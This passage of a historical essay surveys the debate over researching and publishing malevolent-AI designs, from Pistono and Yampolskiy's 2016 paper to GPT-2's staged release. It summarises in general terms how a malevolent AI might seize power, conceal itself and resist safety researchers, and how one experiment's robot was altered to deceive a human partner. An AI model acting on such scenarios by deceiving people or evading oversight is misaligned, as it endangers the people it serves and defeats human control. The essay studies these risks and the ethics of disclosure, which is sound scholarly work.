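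The second condition was closed source code, which its owner keeps secret. Pistono and Yampolskiy gave two arguments against it. The first is that closed software is less secure, so an outsider can more easily corrupt an honest developer's system. They supported this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows how it works. The other argument is that secrecy lets a malicious developer work unobserved, using patents, trade secrets or "national security" as cover. Kerckhoffs' principle does not apply to this argument, because it concerns protecting a system from attackers, and in this case the danger comes from the system's own developer.

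They went so far as to call the existence of non-free software unethical, though they recognised that a worldwide ban was extremely unlikely.

Much of the rest of the paper describes how a malevolent superintelligence might gain power. It could offer companies labour cheaper than any human's and come to control whole industries. It could also lobby legislators, provoke coups and set governments against each other. Pistono and Yampolskiy thought it was unlikely to use open military force, because people would notice and organise a response. The paper ends by listing harms in rough order of severity, beginning with the seizure of resources and going on to slavery, torture and human extinction.

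Most of the paper is a social warning about secretive organisations and weak institutions. It contains very little technical design and no code, training method or experiment, so a programmer who studied it would be hardly any closer to building a harmful system. Anyone who knew only the title, which says the paper is about how to create a malevolent AI, would expect something far more dangerous.

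Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper contains almost no technical detail about malevolent designs, so it gives people worried about data hazards little to object to. Without that detail, the paper also could not demonstrate its thesis that technical knowledge of such designs helps defenders.

### Two limits on publication

Some of that thinness was deliberate, because Pistono and Yampolskiy withheld any details that would help malicious people, were not obvious, and could not be fixed quickly. They had already set this limit in the first version of the paper, so it was not a response to criticism.

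A researcher must withhold a detail only if it is useful to a wrongdoer, not obvious, and hard to fix. She may publish the fact that a wrongdoer could skip safety testing, because that is useful to him but obvious. She may also publish a subtle flaw in one company's robot if the company can repair it within a week. But if she finds a general way to make a harmful AI pass every known inspection, and nobody knows how to detect the deception, she must keep it to herself, even though it is the detail defenders most need of the three.

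By setting the limit, Pistono and Yampolskiy conceded the principle behind the main objection to the proposal, that some true information about malevolent designs would help attackers more than defenders. They could still disagree with their critics about how much information fits that description. They left that judgement to the individual researcher and did not name anyone to whom she could safely report what she withheld.

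Young and Yung's 1996 paper on extortion by encryption shows how restrictive the rule could be. Their method was useful to criminals, and no company could quickly fix the problem. It is debatable whether the method was obvious. It combined an existing crime with existing cryptography, but some experts who heard about it thought it pointless. If it was not obvious, Pistono and Yampolskiy's rule would have kept the details out of print, even though Young and Yung's work is one of the closest precedents for the 2016 proposal.

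The second limit is that solutions should appear before "the problematic source code". It comes at the end of the paper, where Pistono and Yampolskiy challenged the AI safety community to discover and report specific problems that might lead to a malevolent AI. This is stricter than CERT/CC's 45-day rule, which applied whether or not a patch existed. Under the 2016 rule, code stays private indefinitely if nobody finds a solution. But the rule applies only to code, so a researcher could follow it and still publish a full description of the method.

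Pistono and Yampolskiy also mentioned problematic source code, which someone has to write before anyone can decide when to publish it. Their case therefore extended from studying harmful designs to building them. They gave no separate argument for writing the code and did not discuss how to contain it, although the University of Calgary had planned containment carefully even for ordinary computer viruses.

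### The trouble with open source

Pistono and Yampolskiy regarded openness as a protection against malevolent AI. They praised OpenAI, then a new non-profit research company with more than $1 billion in pledges, as a promising step. But they admitted that open code could let people without much technical skill convert a safe AI into a malevolent one, and wrote that it was unclear how to prevent this.

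Their tentative answer was that more people have historically wanted to fix software than to do damage with it. This is a reasonable defence of open code when the danger is a bug, because many volunteers can look for it, and once one of them writes a fix, every honest user can install it. The defence works much less well when the danger is that someone will download a safe system and give it harmful goals. That person is not exploiting a bug, and he will not install a fix that undoes his work. The number of well-meaning people with their own copies makes no difference to him.

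The passage also shows a conflict between the two conditions the paper warns about. An oversight board can supervise a few laboratories, but it would struggle to supervise everyone who downloads a program. Open code makes malicious developers easier to detect than closed code does, but it also gives more people the means to develop malicious AI. Pistono and Yampolskiy saw both dangers and did not try to judge which was greater.

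### Attention and the press

"Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence" cites Bostrom's typology of information hazards for its definition of an "artificial intelligence hazard", a computer-related risk that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication. It later includes the revealing of "informational hazards" among the harms that a malevolent superintelligence might inflict. It does not discuss whether the paper itself might be an attention hazard, another of Bostrom's categories, although its title was bound to attract notice.

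Within days, MIT Technology Review covered the paper under the title *How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*. According to the magazine, security experts spread information about flaws "within their community but not beyond", so that they can correct a flaw before knowledge of it spreads. Pistono and Yampolskiy, however, had cited the profession as one that publishes its attacks. The magazine's account supports confidential study better than it supports open publication.

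Other outlets treated the paper as a warning. SiliconANGLE's *New research paper explains how to create a malevolent AI* (2016) compared a malevolent AI to "a computer virus on steroids" and said there were no known cases yet. It presented resistance to oversight and closed source code as signs the security industry should watch for. Popular Science likened the project to a call from DARPA, the American military's research agency, for people to invent new weapons in their backyards to bring threats to light early. Its writer was not very alarmed by the results, since the worst outcomes on the list were things humans had already done or threatened to do to each other.

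Some coverage misrepresented the work of Pistono and Yampolskiy, who had built nothing. The World Economic Forum republished Yampolskiy's June article under the headline *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*. The blogger Gaskell wrote that researchers had "attempted to deliberately create a malicious intelligence". Readers of these two pieces could easily have concluded that the pair had built such a system, and the paper's title could have added to that impression.

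The coverage shows that the paper drew attention to the idea of malevolent AI, but not that it reached anyone who wanted to build it, or that such a person would have found the paper useful. Fiction had already made evil machines familiar. The idea that a person might design one on purpose was less familiar, but someone who already wanted to do harm could easily think of it, so the attention hazard was probably small. Pistono and Yampolskiy could have reduced it further by choosing a duller title, with almost no loss to defenders.

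### Doctors, attackers and second chances

In his article for The Conversation, Yampolskiy argued that the subject was badly neglected. He estimated that about 100 of the world's roughly 10,000 AI researchers worked full-time on the failures of general-purpose systems. Only about a dozen of those had formal training in relevant fields such as computer security.

The article's comparison with medical research supports studying malevolent AI better than it supports publishing the findings. Doctors can publish what they learn about an existing disease without making it more dangerous, because a virus cannot use their findings, but human attackers can read everything that defenders publish and adapt to it. There was also no existing case of malevolent AI to investigate in 2016. Yampolskiy was proposing to work out in advance what form it might take, and biologists are much more cautious about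 the equivalent research on future diseases.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, October 2016) makes a better argument, which it presents as an implication of the May paper. It argues that a safety mechanism is not functional unless its designers have made it to resist attacks by malevolent people. (The second author, listed as "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.) If anyone with a maintenance password can delete a hospital AI's safety rules, those rules may prevent every accident and still give patients no protection from a disgruntled technician.

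This argument requires only that somebody might attack a system that others depend on, so it holds without a superintelligence or a list of villains. It gives developers a strong reason to study attacks, and perhaps to stage some against their own systems. But they can do both in private, so the argument adds little to the case for publication.

In the October paper, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also identify a limit to the analogy with computer security. When ordinary security fails, the damage is usually tolerable and the defenders get another chance. They thought the same was true of specialised AI systems, but not of a superintelligent one, whose first failure might be the last. They wrote that computer security aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety must aim to reduce it to zero. They believed this was unachievable because every security system eventually fails.

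If they were right, the first premise of the May paper fails in the case that worried Yampolskiy most. Computer security reached its balance through repeated failure and repair. Researchers cannot learn this way when even one failure is unacceptable. They then have more reason both to study attacks in advance and to keep an attack private until someone has a defence. They also have a strong reason not to build a working example. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker said that running a superintelligent system to see how it behaves is not a feasible way to test it.

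They predicted that deliberate incidents would become more frequent and severe as AI improved, but supported their forecasts with a timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016 that excluded those due to hacking or other intentional causes. One entry, on a Microsoft chatbot called Tay that became abusive on Twitter in March 2016, suggests how difficult it is to separate accidents from deliberate incidents. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours. Charisi and colleagues later cited it as an example of manipulation, because users had quickly trained it to make objectionable statements. Those users needed no technical knowledge, so a study confined to how experts might design a malevolent AI would have missed them.

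### A robot with one line changed

Pistono and Yampolskiy wrote about malevolent design in general terms, while Vanderelst and Winfield, two roboticists in Bristol, built a small example. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), they started with a robot they had programmed to help people and asked how much they would have to change to make it do the opposite.

The experiment was a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Vanderelst and Winfield used two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot played a human and the other played its assistant. Two spots on the floor served as buttons. Moving onto the correct one earned a notional reward, and moving onto the wrong one brought a penalty. The "human" headed for one of the buttons without knowing which was correct, but the assistant knew.

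About once a second, the assistant's program evaluated five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. For each action, it simulated where both robots would end up. It predicted the human's choice from the direction of movement and assumed the human would follow any advice the assistant gave. It then scored each robot's predicted position with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is the distance from the wrong button. The score is close to 0 at the wrong button and approaches 1 far away from it. The program chose the action with the highest total score if the highest and lowest totals differed by more than 0.2.

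The robot's character depended on whose score counted towards the total. Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of code to produce three versions.

| Version | What counts towards the total | If the human heads for the correct button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Does not interfere | Waves and points to the correct button |
| Competitive | The assistant's own score | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
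| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

In the three runs shown for each condition, the robots behaved as the table describes. The aggressive robot gained nothing by winning, so it never went to the correct button itself and only made the human lose.

Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment is a literal case of Pistono and Yampolskiy's remark about inverting safety advice. To help someone, a robot must predict what that person will do and represent what they want. Vanderelst and Winfield argued that anyone can use the same abilities to do harm, and that the danger grows as robots understand people better. The experiment shows this clearly for a robot whose values are set in one line of code that a programmer can find and edit. It is less informative about a system that learns its behaviour from examples, which may have no such line.

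The experiment also didn't measure how easily a robot could deceive a real person. The "human" was a machine programmed to follow the assistant's advice, so the deception was certain to work. Because the game was so simple and the runs so few, the result is best understood as a proof of concept.

Vanderelst and Winfield published their full method, including the change that made the robot aggressive, and said they were making their code and films available. This was consistent with Pistono and Yampolskiy's first limit, because the change was obvious to any programmer and a knee-high robot that gives bad advice about a floor button is of no use to a criminal. The study shows that researchers can sometimes build and publish a harmful design with very little risk if they choose a simple enough system.

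They also considered a defence in which a manufacturer would require each robot to check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing unethical robots would require legislation because engineering could not do it. Yampolskiy had similarly written in his taxonomy that very little could be done about malevolent AI until the law recognised its deliberate creation as a crime. Neither conclusion depends on knowing the details of a harmful design. If the remedy is mainly legal, defenders may need a convincing demonstration more than detailed technical instructions.

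The demonstration later became part of an argument against building ethical robots at all. After Vanderelst presented a new version of the paper at a conference in New Orleans, Winfield (2018) wrote in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* that the ease of the transformation was "hardly surprising". He recalled thinking two years earlier that the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. He now seriously doubted that it was wise to put ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other safety-critical machines, even under strong regulation, because unscrupulous people might corrupt it. The experiment alone cannot explain why he changed his mind, because he had known its result since 2016. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues later surveyed the arguments on both sides in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* and found good initial reasons for trying to build ethical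 machines, along with risks that their makers would have to manage.

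## The information-hazard objection, 2016 to 2018

Nobody appears to have published a point-by-point rebuttal of Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper. Charisi and colleagues cited it in 2017 for the idea that people might deliberately build an unethical AI system, and raised no objection to it. But Yampolskiy was one of those colleagues, so the citation is weak evidence of how others received the paper.

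The case against the 2016 proposal therefore consists of general arguments that philosophers and biosecurity researchers developed mostly for other technologies. Three come from Bostrom's 2011 typology: a detailed design can serve as a blueprint, a general idea can be enough for a capable attacker, and discussion can direct an attacker's search. A fourth is that a catastrophe may leave no time for a repair. All four are mainly arguments against publishing, although the first also gives some reason not to build.

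### Designs as blueprints

Publishing a working design for a harmful AI saves attackers the work of inventing it, but even an unpublished design can reach them. Bostrom described a country that develops a new weapon, loses the secret to spies or imitators, and then faces the same weapon in enemy hands. He suggested that the United States might be wise not to pursue electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies on electronics more than its adversaries do. By the same reasoning, a society that depends heavily on AI should hesitate to build systems designed to turn AI against it.

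Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper contained no design for a malevolent AI, but it asked other researchers to discover and report specific problems. Researchers who did so would eventually produce the kind of detail the paper lacked. Supporters of the whole programme therefore have to show that people defending against malevolent AI need such details too.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which secrecy hindered work on defences. In 2013, researchers identified what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison. Existing antitoxins did not appear to work against it, so the researchers got a journal's permission to publish their findings without the genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from would-be poisoners, but also from most of the laboratories that might have developed a treatment. The secrecy prolonged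 a false alarm, because when other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked after all.

Defenders may therefore need exact details, but that doesn't mean everyone should have them. The samples that settled the question went to particular laboratories. Lewis and colleagues proposed disclosing hazardous information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. For a detailed design, that will often mean sharing it privately with people who can build a defence.

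They also suggested a way to judge how dangerous a single detail is. If a harmful project requires several pieces of knowledge, the most hazardous one to publish is the hardest to discover, and any piece matters less while many others are missing. A researcher applying this test to a harmful AI design would have to ask what an attacker still lacked, which might be computing power or money instead of knowledge.

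### Ideas without details

Leaving out the details does not stop an attacker who can work them out from the general idea. The usual reply is that an attacker this capable would have had the idea anyway.

The history of nuclear physics gives the reply some support. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), a paper about the risks of acting on one's own judgement, recounts that Rotblat at first vowed to tell no one. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. His silence could have delayed the idea's spread only if all of them had kept silent too.

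Much of what Pistono and Yampolskiy wrote was even easier to think of, and anyone able to build a superintelligent machine could have imagined misusing it without reading their paper. Popular Science noted that one of their scenarios had already appeared in *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that gave English the word "robot" in 1921.

But obviousness is an awkward defence for research that involves building something. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to control mouse numbers added a gene to the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed mice that had been vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared the paper would show terrorists how to defeat the smallpox vaccine. According to Lewis and colleagues, another group at the same institution thought the result had been predictable, so it concluded that the scientists should never have attempted the work.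 Publishing a result that everyone can foresee does little harm, but there is also less reason to run the experiment.

Some experts still defended the mousepox paper, crediting it with showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough and with prompting work on smallpox drugs. An obvious danger may get little attention until someone demonstrates it.

Whether it is safe to share an easily discovered idea also depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues reasoned that a few highly skilled attackers probably know the idea already or will soon find it, so sharing it mostly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them might not think of the idea on their own. Pistono and Yampolskiy's list of possible makers included both kinds.

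To do harm, an unskilled attacker must also be able to act on what he learns. Lewis and colleagues contrasted nuclear weapons, which only states could build even with perfect knowledge, with a flaw in banking software, which one person could exploit. In 2016 nobody could build a malevolent superintelligence, so the idea of one had little practical use. But Lewis and colleagues advised judging a hazard by both the technology's present state and where it is heading. If someone else supplies a capable AI, a person who could never have built it may need only an idea for how to misuse it.

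### Directing the attacker's search

Familiar information can still be an attention hazard, so Pistono and Yampolskiy could not dismiss the hazard by pointing out that their scenarios were already known. Their own account of the subject supports Bostrom's reasoning. They wrote that the ways of building hazardous software were "limited only by one's imagination", and an attacker with that many options would benefit from a list of the most promising ones.

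Lewis and colleagues gave two historical examples. The first was al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons, though accounts of how that interest began conflict. The second was Japan, which developed and used biological weapons in the Second World War. They cited a history in which the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty, alerted Japan to the weapons' potential because Japan inferred that the Western powers would hardly have renounced something useless. Such a motive is difficult to establish, and Japan might have pursued the weapons anyway. The example also shows a drawback of avoiding the hazard, since countries cannot agree to ban a weapon without mentioning it.

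The best reply is that defenders have to search too, and in 2016 most of them had not started. Yampolskiy complained that many researchers still doubted that intelligent machines could pose any danger. If he was right, defenders had more to learn from a public warning than attackers did, at least until defenders were paying attention. Bostrom was inclined to agree about risk research in general, writing that one likes to believe that investigating a risk tends on balance to reduce it. He offered this as a hope, without evidence.

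Lewis and colleagues warned that arguing publicly over whether to suppress a finding draws attention to it, reveals to attackers which methods experts fear, and rewards researchers who want notoriety. These concerns might explain why nobody wrote a detailed rebuttal of the 2016 paper, though it is at least as likely that few people thought it dangerous enough to need one.

### No time for a repair

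Most mistakes do limited damage because somebody catches them. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gave the example of a researcher who can safely pass on a promising malaria drug that may have side effects, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to find such dangers. By contrast, governments in the 1920s had no effective way to detect and regulate pollution, so nothing stopped companies from putting lead in petrol.

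Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher at Oxford, concluded that people should take the most care where society has no protections in place. He named three such situations: a small chance of an extreme disaster, a poorly regulated field, and a new technology. He thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, fit all three.

Pistono and Yampolskiy's own predictions make the problem look worse. They expected a malevolent AI to conceal itself for as long as possible, so that people would have no time to organise a defence. They suggested that researchers who understood such a system well enough might repair it and make it friendly, but they also expected its makers to equip it to resist any safety researcher who tried to neutralise it.

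Supporters of the research can reply that if defenders will have no time after an attack, they must prepare before it, and they cannot prepare for something they do not understand. This is a strong argument for study, but it justifies publication only if the people who must prepare cannot learn of the danger any other way. Pistono and Yampolskiy had withheld useful, non-obvious details of problems that nobody could quickly fix, so their position on this point was close to their critics'.

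Armstrong's distinction between current and future AI limits the objection. If researchers showed how to corrupt an ordinary 2016 product, such as a chatbot, its maker could withdraw it, as Microsoft did with Tay. The objection applies fully only to systems that people could not switch off or replace in time.

### Deciding alone

Even if everyone agreed on how to weigh these considerations, individual researchers would sometimes weigh them wrongly. Bostrom and colleagues showed that this becomes a serious problem when many people can each publish without the others' consent. They imagined a team of vaccine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the team think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one member disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

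They called this the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can take an action alone, the group will take it too often, because the person who most overestimates its value decides for everyone. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

Suppose that publishing a certain design would do more harm than good, and that N researchers know the design. Each independently has a chance p of wrongly deciding to publish. A given researcher stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them publishes is therefore

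1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each researcher independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one of them does so is 23% in a group of five, about 64% in a group of 20, and 92% in a group of 50. To bring the risk for a group of 20 down to 5%, each member could make the mistake only about once in 390 such decisions.

The calculation assumes that the researchers all want to do what is best, that none is reckless, and that their errors are random rather than biased towards publishing. It also assumes that the errors are independent, but researchers in one field read the same papers and share many of the same beliefs. If all 20 always made the same mistake together, the chance of publication would be only 5%. The figure for a real group probably lies between 5% and the figure for independent errors.

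Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence, although this may spread the information they are worried about. Each person can also demand a wider margin of benefit before acting, and widen it as the number of people who could act increases. Finally, they can defer to a vote even when they disagree with the result, which Bostrom and colleagues summed up as "comply in action, defy in thought". If 20 researchers each had an independent 5% chance of error, a majority would be wrong less than once in a billion votes. Shared errors would make real votes much less reliable.

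Scientists have shown this kind of restraint before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the agreement until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines for resuming the work.

The curse applies directly to the 2016 proposal. Pistono and Yampolskiy decided for themselves which details of their work to withhold. They asked other researchers to publish solutions before they published problematic code, but did not suggest that anyone seek a second opinion before publishing. If several researchers had taken up their challenge and found the same dangerous design, the least cautious of them would have determined whether it became public.

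Bostrom and colleagues raised a difficulty with their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, but he would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. A critic cited this concession in the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues had already answered that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They added that scholars of past ages may have been too deferential, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Modern science rewards those who publish first, so scholars may no longer need that push.

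Another forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, disputes the common belief that the curse afflicts everyone who can act alone. In the original paper, too, sufficiently rational people allow for the curse and largely escape it, even without communicating. Few people adjust for it well, but a researcher who knows about the curse can at least ask why nobody else has published the same thing.

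Giving many people a veto creates the opposite problem, because a review system can then withhold too much. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that the mathematics is the same when any one person can block an action. If a useful paper needed the approval of 20 reviewers, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, at least one would block it 64% of the time.

### The bird flu papers

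Biologists had already argued publicly over whether to publish a dangerous result. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling the altered virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

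The American government, which had helped fund the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside advisers, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either in full and advised the journals to remove the details others would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its members judged that the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the risk that someone would use the research to make a weapon. Under the plan described in *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, certain authorised researchers would still have received the full details.

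In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted a year. The board met again in March, reviewed revised versions of the two papers, and reversed its advice. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that it voted unanimously to recommend publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for the other. The board had no legal power to stop publication.

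The reversal did not settle the argument. Opponents of the research thought the published genetic sequences would make it much easier for a malicious person to create a dangerous flu strain, and that the scientists had created a risk instead of addressing one. Supporters replied that health authorities needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Six years later, Lewis and colleagues considered the dispute largely unresolved.

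The supporters' argument depends on the possibility that the same flu virus could evolve naturally. Publishing the mutations helped people watch for a natural outbreak without making one more likely. Malevolent AI, by contrast, is always designed deliberately, so publishing research on how to build it could help someone do it. Pistono and Yampolskiy did hope that their work would also help people prevent AI systems from becoming dangerous unintentionally. That would be a similar benefit, but a large one only if systems that become dangerous by accident had a good deal in common with those designed to be dangerous.

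The board also reviewed the papers too late for redaction to prevent a laboratory escape or an attention hazard, because the viruses already existed and Fouchier had publicly announced his result. American policy then moved towards reviewing experiments before funding them. Under its 2013 framework, the Department of Health and Human Services could fund certain H5N1 experiments only if the resulting virus could evolve naturally and no safer method could answer the same question.

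Epstein considers the requirement about natural evolution the most important in the framework. A virus that would never arise naturally poses a threat only if the research goes wrong, so studying it brings great danger and little benefit. A comparable rule for AI would let researchers build only harmful systems that someone else was likely to build anyway. It would be harder to apply, because researchers would have to predict what attackers will invent. Even the American policy of 2024 covered only government-funded research, and a similar limit would exempt much of private companies' AI research.

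### Advice on openness in 2018

Yampolskiy soon helped to write a report that was more cautious about publication, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It set out the conclusions of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and of research that followed. Its 26 authors also included several OpenAI employees. The report covered only technology that existed or might plausibly appear within five years, so it left out the superintelligent systems discussed in the 2016 paper.

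"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) made four main recommendations, none of which called for secrecy. It asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and asked researchers to take misuse seriously and warn the people concerned when they could foresee it. It also recommended borrowing good practices from fields with more experience, such as computer security, and bringing more kinds of people into the discussion. Of these practices, it most clearly favoured red teaming, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find weaknesses. Red teaming is a form of the study that Pistono and Yampolskiy had proposed, but an organisation can do it without publishing anything.

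They treated openness as a question for further research. AI researchers at the time commonly published their methods and often their code, and Brundage and colleagues thought that this gave malicious people more powerful tools. They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing a finding or withhold it altogether, and suggested several arrangements to investigate:

- Researchers in sensitive areas could assess the risks of a result before publishing it.
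- A company could let customers use an AI system through a central service without giving them its technical details.
- Researchers could share some results only with organisations that met standards of security and ethics.

Brundage and colleagues stressed that openness had clear benefits and did not endorse any of these arrangements outright. They warned that companies should not use the danger of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and wanted anyone who restricted publication to publicly explain why. They also thought it might be better not to model controls on AI on the export controls that governments had once applied to encryption software.

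Brundage and colleagues described openness as a spectrum that runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of a program in ordinary language), to source code, a trained model and a tutorial. The less a researcher releases, the more skill and computing power another person needs to reproduce the result, which hinders both criminals and honest researchers. For example, Brundage and colleagues thought that a program for imitating a particular person's voice might be too risky to publish in full, though they recognised that security testers could make good use of it.

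They also considered whom a researcher should tell about a dangerous finding, a question Pistono and Yampolskiy had left open. They imagined institutions that would hold back a discovery until a defence was ready but still credit its discoverer for being first, which would remove one motive for publishing too early. But they did not know what the equivalent of a patch for an AI system would be, or how much notice its developers should get. They also asked whether everyone should assume that AI systems are insecure until someone proves otherwise, in which case private warnings might be unnecessary.

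By co-writing this document, Yampolskiy showed that he was willing to support a search for alternatives to open publication. This does not mean he had abandoned his earlier view, since he had already accepted some limits on publication in 2016, and a document written by 26 people need not reflect every opinion of each.

### The Prague panel

In August 2018, an audience member at a conference on human-level AI in Prague asked five panellists to imagine a scientist who has worked out how to build an artificial general intelligence that is evil or useful only for malicious purposes, and to say whether the scientist should publish. Futurism reported the exchange in *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?*

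Hava Siegelmann, a programme manager at DARPA, answered first and urged the scientist to publish immediately. She had earlier told Futurism that no technology is evil in itself, though people may misuse it. The magazine explained that others might find good uses for the design once they saw it. The questioner then clarified that the panellists should assume no good could ever come of the system.

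The other four answered this narrower question. Irakli Beridze, who headed a United Nations centre for AI and robotics, said "Don't publish it!" Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed a centre at Cambridge that studied existential risk and had co-written the report on malicious use, agreed. Tak Lo, a partner at a firm that invests in AI companies, said that the scientist should sell the system to him, and the audience laughed. Alexey Turchin, a writer on AI risk whose list of possible AI failures Pistono and Yampolskiy had cited, compared the system to a grenade, which a trained soldier might be trusted to hold but a small child should never be given. He wanted only the most trustworthy people to have dangerous algorithms.

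The panel answered a narrower question than the one the 2016 proposal raised, so its answers shouldn't be counted as votes on that proposal. Siegelmann favored publishing because people might find a good use for the system, but the clarification ruled that out before anyone else spoke. It also ruled out Pistono and Yampolskiy's main reason for publishing, that defenders would learn something useful. Lewis and colleagues doubted that anyone could draw up a list of purely harmful biological information, and a real AI design would probably be just as hard to classify. The scientist in the question had already found the design, so the panel never had to consider whether anyone should have looked for it.

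## Language models and the first systematic test of the analogy, 2019 to 2020

Six months after the Prague panel, OpenAI faced a practical version of the panel's question. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of coherent English, and declined to release the full version. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It was not a malevolent AI, but it could write propaganda as well as poetry. The decision to withhold the full model led AI researchers to argue about whether publication would help attackers or defenders more, and many borrowed their arguments from computer security.

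### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, listed ways people might misuse the model: writing misleading news, impersonating others online, and mass-producing abusive posts, spam and fraudulent emails. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the training data. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the older name for coordinated disclosure.

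OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish their copies. It hoped only to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It said it was not sure the decision was right.

The borrowed name did not fit very well, because OpenAI was worried about people's readiness to trust written text, which no vendor could patch. Later that year, the AI researcher Andrew Ng described a related difficulty in *How Should We Manage AI threats?* An acquaintance had once told him about a project to generate fake comments on news articles. Ng discussed it privately with a few colleagues, but none of them knew what to do, and there was no obvious place to report it. He said nothing publicly for years and still did not know whether that had been right.

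In May OpenAI turned its delay into a staged release, publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and looking for signs of misuse after each. It had released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) in February, and it followed this with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion, the full model, in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Meanwhile it gave four research organisations early access to the larger versions so that they could study misuse, detection and bias.

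### Arguments over the delay

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers called the decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could make sustainable progress only if researchers considered the impact and misuse of what they released.

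The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, set out a case for release because he thought that side had received little careful attention. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, estimated that someone could train a copy of GPT-2 in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. A government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, but many of the people who would have to resist the campaign could not. Withholding the model might therefore do little to stop the most dangerous attackers while depriving defenders of a tool they needed.

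Howard also saw a good reason to wait, because he expected the delay to give people at least a couple of months to prepare. He compared a sudden release to publishing a software flaw without warning. But he thought the hardest step in technology is often showing that something can be done at all. OpenAI had done that publicly on the first day, so withholding the full model could not remove any idea hazard GPT-2 posed. Howard concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

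Whittlestone and Ovadya, in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced the disagreement to different beliefs about how much harm misuse and secrecy each do, whether withholding research prevents misuse, and whether much more dangerous systems will arrive soon. A person who thought GPT-2 harmless could still support delaying its release as practice for a later model. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after other organisations had released larger language models, because it wanted to provide a complete test of staged release.

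### A fake-news generator built to study defences

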